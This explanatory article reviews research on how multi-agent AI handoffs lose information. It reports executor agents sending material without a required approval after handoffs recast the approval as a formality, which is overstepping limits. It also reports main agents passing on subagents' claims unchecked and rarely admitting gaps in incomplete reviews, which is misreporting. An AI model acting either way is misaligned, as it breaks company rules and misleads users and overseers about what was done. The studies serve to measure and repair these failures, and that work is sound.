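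*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company wants to send a vendor a redacted summary of its security controls before a deadline. The first agent finds that company policy requires a security review before anyone shares this material, and that nobody has approved it. The handoff still mentions the approval, but as "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing, then asks to send the summary anyway.

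If another agent then told the user, "Summary sent, security approval to follow," the user would learn that the approval was still pending but not that sending the summary broke a rule.

### How a requirement becomes a formality

Sun and colleagues ran each of their tests in three stages:

1. A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies the requirement.
2. A generator writes a handoff, such as a summary or a plan. Its instructions vary. It might have to fit the requirement into an existing plan, for instance, or leave the approval to the next agent.
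3. An executor chooses an action. It sees the task and the handoff, but not the policy.

The reviewer identified the requirement correctly in all 1,296 main runs, so any loss came later. A requirement counted as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out information needed to act on it.

| Kind of handoff | Requirement weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
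|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary in a format that keeps the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| A similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

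Repeated summarising damaged handoffs the most, weakening nearly every requirement, but it led to a forbidden action only about half as often as leaving the approval to the next agent did. Checking only the final actions would therefore have missed most of the damage.

These figures don't measure how often agents lose requirements in ordinary work, because the tasks were synthetic, most conditions deliberately put pressure on the requirement, and the executor was told to treat caveats as non-blocking. The "several summaries in a row" also came from a single response that simulated a chain of agents. Results varied widely between models. Across all conditions, the share of weakened requirements ranged from 16 percent for one Qwen model to 70 percent for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 23 percent but never chose a forbidden action.

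### What restored the requirement

A complete statement of the requirement had four parts: an instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person or team that could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two versions of the executor. Without repairs, the executor chose a forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time and identified the requirement as binding 6.2 percent of the time. With all four parts added, it never chose one, and it identified the requirement as binding 99.2 percent of the time.

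The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only that instruction eliminated forbidden actions, while stating only the missing condition reduced their rate from 81.2 to 73.4 percent. Repeating that nobody had approved the summary helped little unless the handoff also made clear that the summary could not be sent without approval.

The researchers also left the damaged handoffs alone and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still damaged. The executor would probably not send the summary, yet an agent that later used the same handoff to write the user's report would read that the approval was a formality.

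### A field name that never reached the programmer

Requirements can weaken in many ways, and judging whether one has takes some interpretation. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models build AI agents for businesses, measured the loss of something easier to check. In the paper's own set-up, a main agent interviews a simulated business user, then writes instructions for a coding subagent, which sees only those instructions and any files already in the workspace.

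Claude Opus 4.8 built a program to check documents for policy violations. The main agent had the information that each document would arrive in a field called `file_data`, but it described the text to the subagent only as "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

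A field name either appears in the instructions and code or doesn't, so software could search for it. When a build used the wrong input or output fields, Srivastava and colleagues classified the cause as one of the following:

- **Hand-off loss:** The main agent had the field name but never passed it on.
- **Elicitation gap:** The main agent never obtained the name.
- **Implementation error:** The main agent passed the name on, but the subagent still got it wrong.

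Hand-off loss affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), all involving the missing `file_data` field. Another 25 failures involved output field names, but none was a hand-off loss, because the main agent had never obtained the names in 19 cases and the subagent had made an error in the other six.

The 9.9 percent figure is a lower bound because the researchers counted a failure as an implementation error if the main agent passed the name on only after the subagent had written the code. The denominator also includes many builds that didn't need `file_data`, and among the 126 builds that had to read attachments, the rate was 23 percent. Most of the losses came from the document-review task, where builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

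Stronger models generally did better. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the field name in all 18 of their attachment builds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight.

The study also had three of the models build the same products in their own companies' coding tools, where the agent that read the specification could also write the code. None of those builds failed to read attachments. This suggests that the handoff caused the losses, but the setups also differed in other ways. The coding tools supplied the specification as a file, and Claude Code used more tokens on average. Giving the subagent the same file might have prevented the losses without combining the two roles.

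### Accurate messages that don't contain the answer

In the document-review build, the main agent left the field name out of the instructions, although there was room for it. Some message formats can't carry the necessary information at all. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three requirements for successful communication: the format must be able to hold enough information (sufficiency), the sender must include the relevant part (selection), and the recipient must use it correctly (utilization).

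To illustrate the first, they describe an order for one of two equally likely types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each reports only its own estimate that the two match, both will correctly report 50 percent, whatever they know. The loss is the difference between two uncertainties:

```
information lost = uncertainty given the reports
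                   - uncertainty given all the evidence
                 = 1 bit - 0 bits
                 = 1 bit
```

Both reports are accurate, but a third agent can't work out from them whether the order was correct. A more capable writer couldn't either, because no amount of processing can recover information that the reports left out (the data processing inequality).

Chu and Shen tested a harder version with capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications did so in all 60. Two of the models reported their probabilities exactly, so their mistakes came from the format.

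In the selection test, one agent had an error code and another had a manual. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents answered 74 of 100 questions when the second agent had to send part of the manual without knowing the code, and all 100 when the first agent sent the code before the second replied. But with a different model, Gemma, the first agent failed to send the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

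Asking first also wasn't always necessary. A compact encoding could fit a manual of up to 64 entries into one message, and the agents then did just as well without asking.

Sometimes the recipient had all the information it needed and still got the answer wrong. With a complete 1,024-entry manual in the message, a 27-billion-parameter model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when allowed eight times as much reasoning. These were small models and artificial tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the limits of the probability reports apply to any model.

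In the vendor example, a handoff containing only "risk: 20 percent" would fail the first requirement. The final writer could tell the user how risky the plan seemed, but not that an approval was missing.

### A rationale that the verifier ignores

An agent may also pass on the reasons for its answer. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026), a solver sends an answer and a rationale to a verifier, which also receives the evidence. The verifier returns a final answer and judges whether the evidence supports it. The researchers kept the evidence and the proposed answer the same but varied the rationales, rewording some harmlessly and corrupting others, for instance by replacing a name or date with a wrong one.

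One study used 400 questions that require combining facts from several sources. Leaving out the rationale changed the accuracy of the final answers by no more than one percentage point on any of the three question sets. Corrupting it changed the verifier's judgement of support in 34 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 4 percent for harmless rewording. The final answer changed less often, in 2 to 30 percent of cases. The rationale therefore mainly affected whether the verifier approved the answer.

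The instructions asked the verifier to check the rationale. Without that request, corruption changed 10 to 22 percent of the judgements.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the exception. When it was the verifier, corrupting the rationale changed its judgement in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. Zhang and Wu suggest that R1 may have judged the answer from the evidence and largely disregarded the rationale. This protected it from bad rationales, but also made its approval weak evidence that a rationale was sound.

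A rough calculation shows how little a verifier helps when it misses most faulty rationales. Zhang and Wu found unfaithful errors in 11 of 100 unaltered rationales. Suppose a verifier approves all 89 sound rationales but rejects only 8 percent of the faulty ones. It will then approve about 10 of the 11 faulty ones, so about 10 percent of the rationales it approves will be faulty, compared with 11 percent before verification.

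A user therefore can't trust the rationale just because the verifier approved the answer. If the verifier approved a wrong answer, the user also can't blame a faulty rationale, because correcting it would probably not have changed the verdict. The rationale may still be a true account of how the solver reached its answer, but the final writer would be wrong to present it as the reason the verifier approved the answer.

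A verifier that responds to rationales can still accept bad ones. In a blind check of ten cases where the main verifier had accepted a corrupted rationale, a human judged nine of the outputs unsupported or unclear. Asking the verifier to judge the answer and the rationale separately worked better. On 100 questions with corrupted rationales, it judged the answer supported 84 to 90 percent of the time but the rationale faithful only 11 or 12 percent of the time. A final writer with both verdicts could tell the user that the answer seems right but the stated reasons don't.

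### Missing figures and missing doubt

The handoffs in these studies mostly led to an action or a verdict, but *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) tested a system meant to pass information to a reader. The system, LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), uses three agents. One interviews a research paper's author, a second turns the interview into a structured record, and a third answers readers' questions from that record.

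Details were lost early. For example, a paper's "94.3% accuracy" might be recorded as "high accuracy". Human evaluators judged that the record captured a paper's main contributions with about 85 to 90 percent accuracy, but its detailed methods and statistics with only 60 to 70 percent.

The researchers also ran the second agent ten times on the same interview, varying the randomness of its output. A limitation the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records. If three successive handoffs each had an independent 70 percent chance of keeping such a limitation, it would reach the reader about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

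The record also did not properly distinguish what the author had said from what the second agent had inferred, or firm claims from uncertain ones, and the third agent presented them all with equal confidence. When readers asked for information that wasn't in the record, the third agent made up a plausible answer 31 percent of the time, so the second agent's omissions could lead to false statements.

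This was a small, preliminary test with five papers and 50 questions, and newer models might do better.

### Claims passed on without checking

A main agent can relay a subagent's message accurately and still mislead the user if the message is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some evidence of this. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the safety assessment with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5 noted that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. According to its review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

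Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it plans to analyse settings with several agents. It did not publish the measurements, so outsiders can't tell how often Opus 5 does this or how many of the claims are false.

Users may not know that subagents were involved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to. A user who reads "All the files are safe" may assume that the agent writing the message inspected them. "A subagent reported that all the files are safe, and I haven't checked" would be accurate even if the subagent was wrong. The difference matters because main agents in the subagent experiment on file reviews rarely admitted the gaps in incomplete reviews.

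### Four points at which a finding can change

The missing security approval could go wrong at any of these points, and each would need a different check:

| Where distortion enters | What might happen to the finding | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The first agent describes the summary but doesn't mention the approval. | Compare the handoff with the company's records. |
| Compression | "The security team must approve this first" becomes "security review pending". | Compare each handoff with the one before it. |
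| Loss of strength | The approval becomes a formality. | Check whether the handoff still forbids sending the summary. |
| Unchecked relay | The writer tells the user that the review is complete because another agent said so. | Look for the approval itself. |

A user who receives only the final message can't make any of these comparisons. A system could allow them by passing along the original finding with each agent's summary. Srivastava and colleagues plan a simple version of this. They will give their coding subagent the interface specification as a file, so that it no longer depends on the main agent to repeat the field names.
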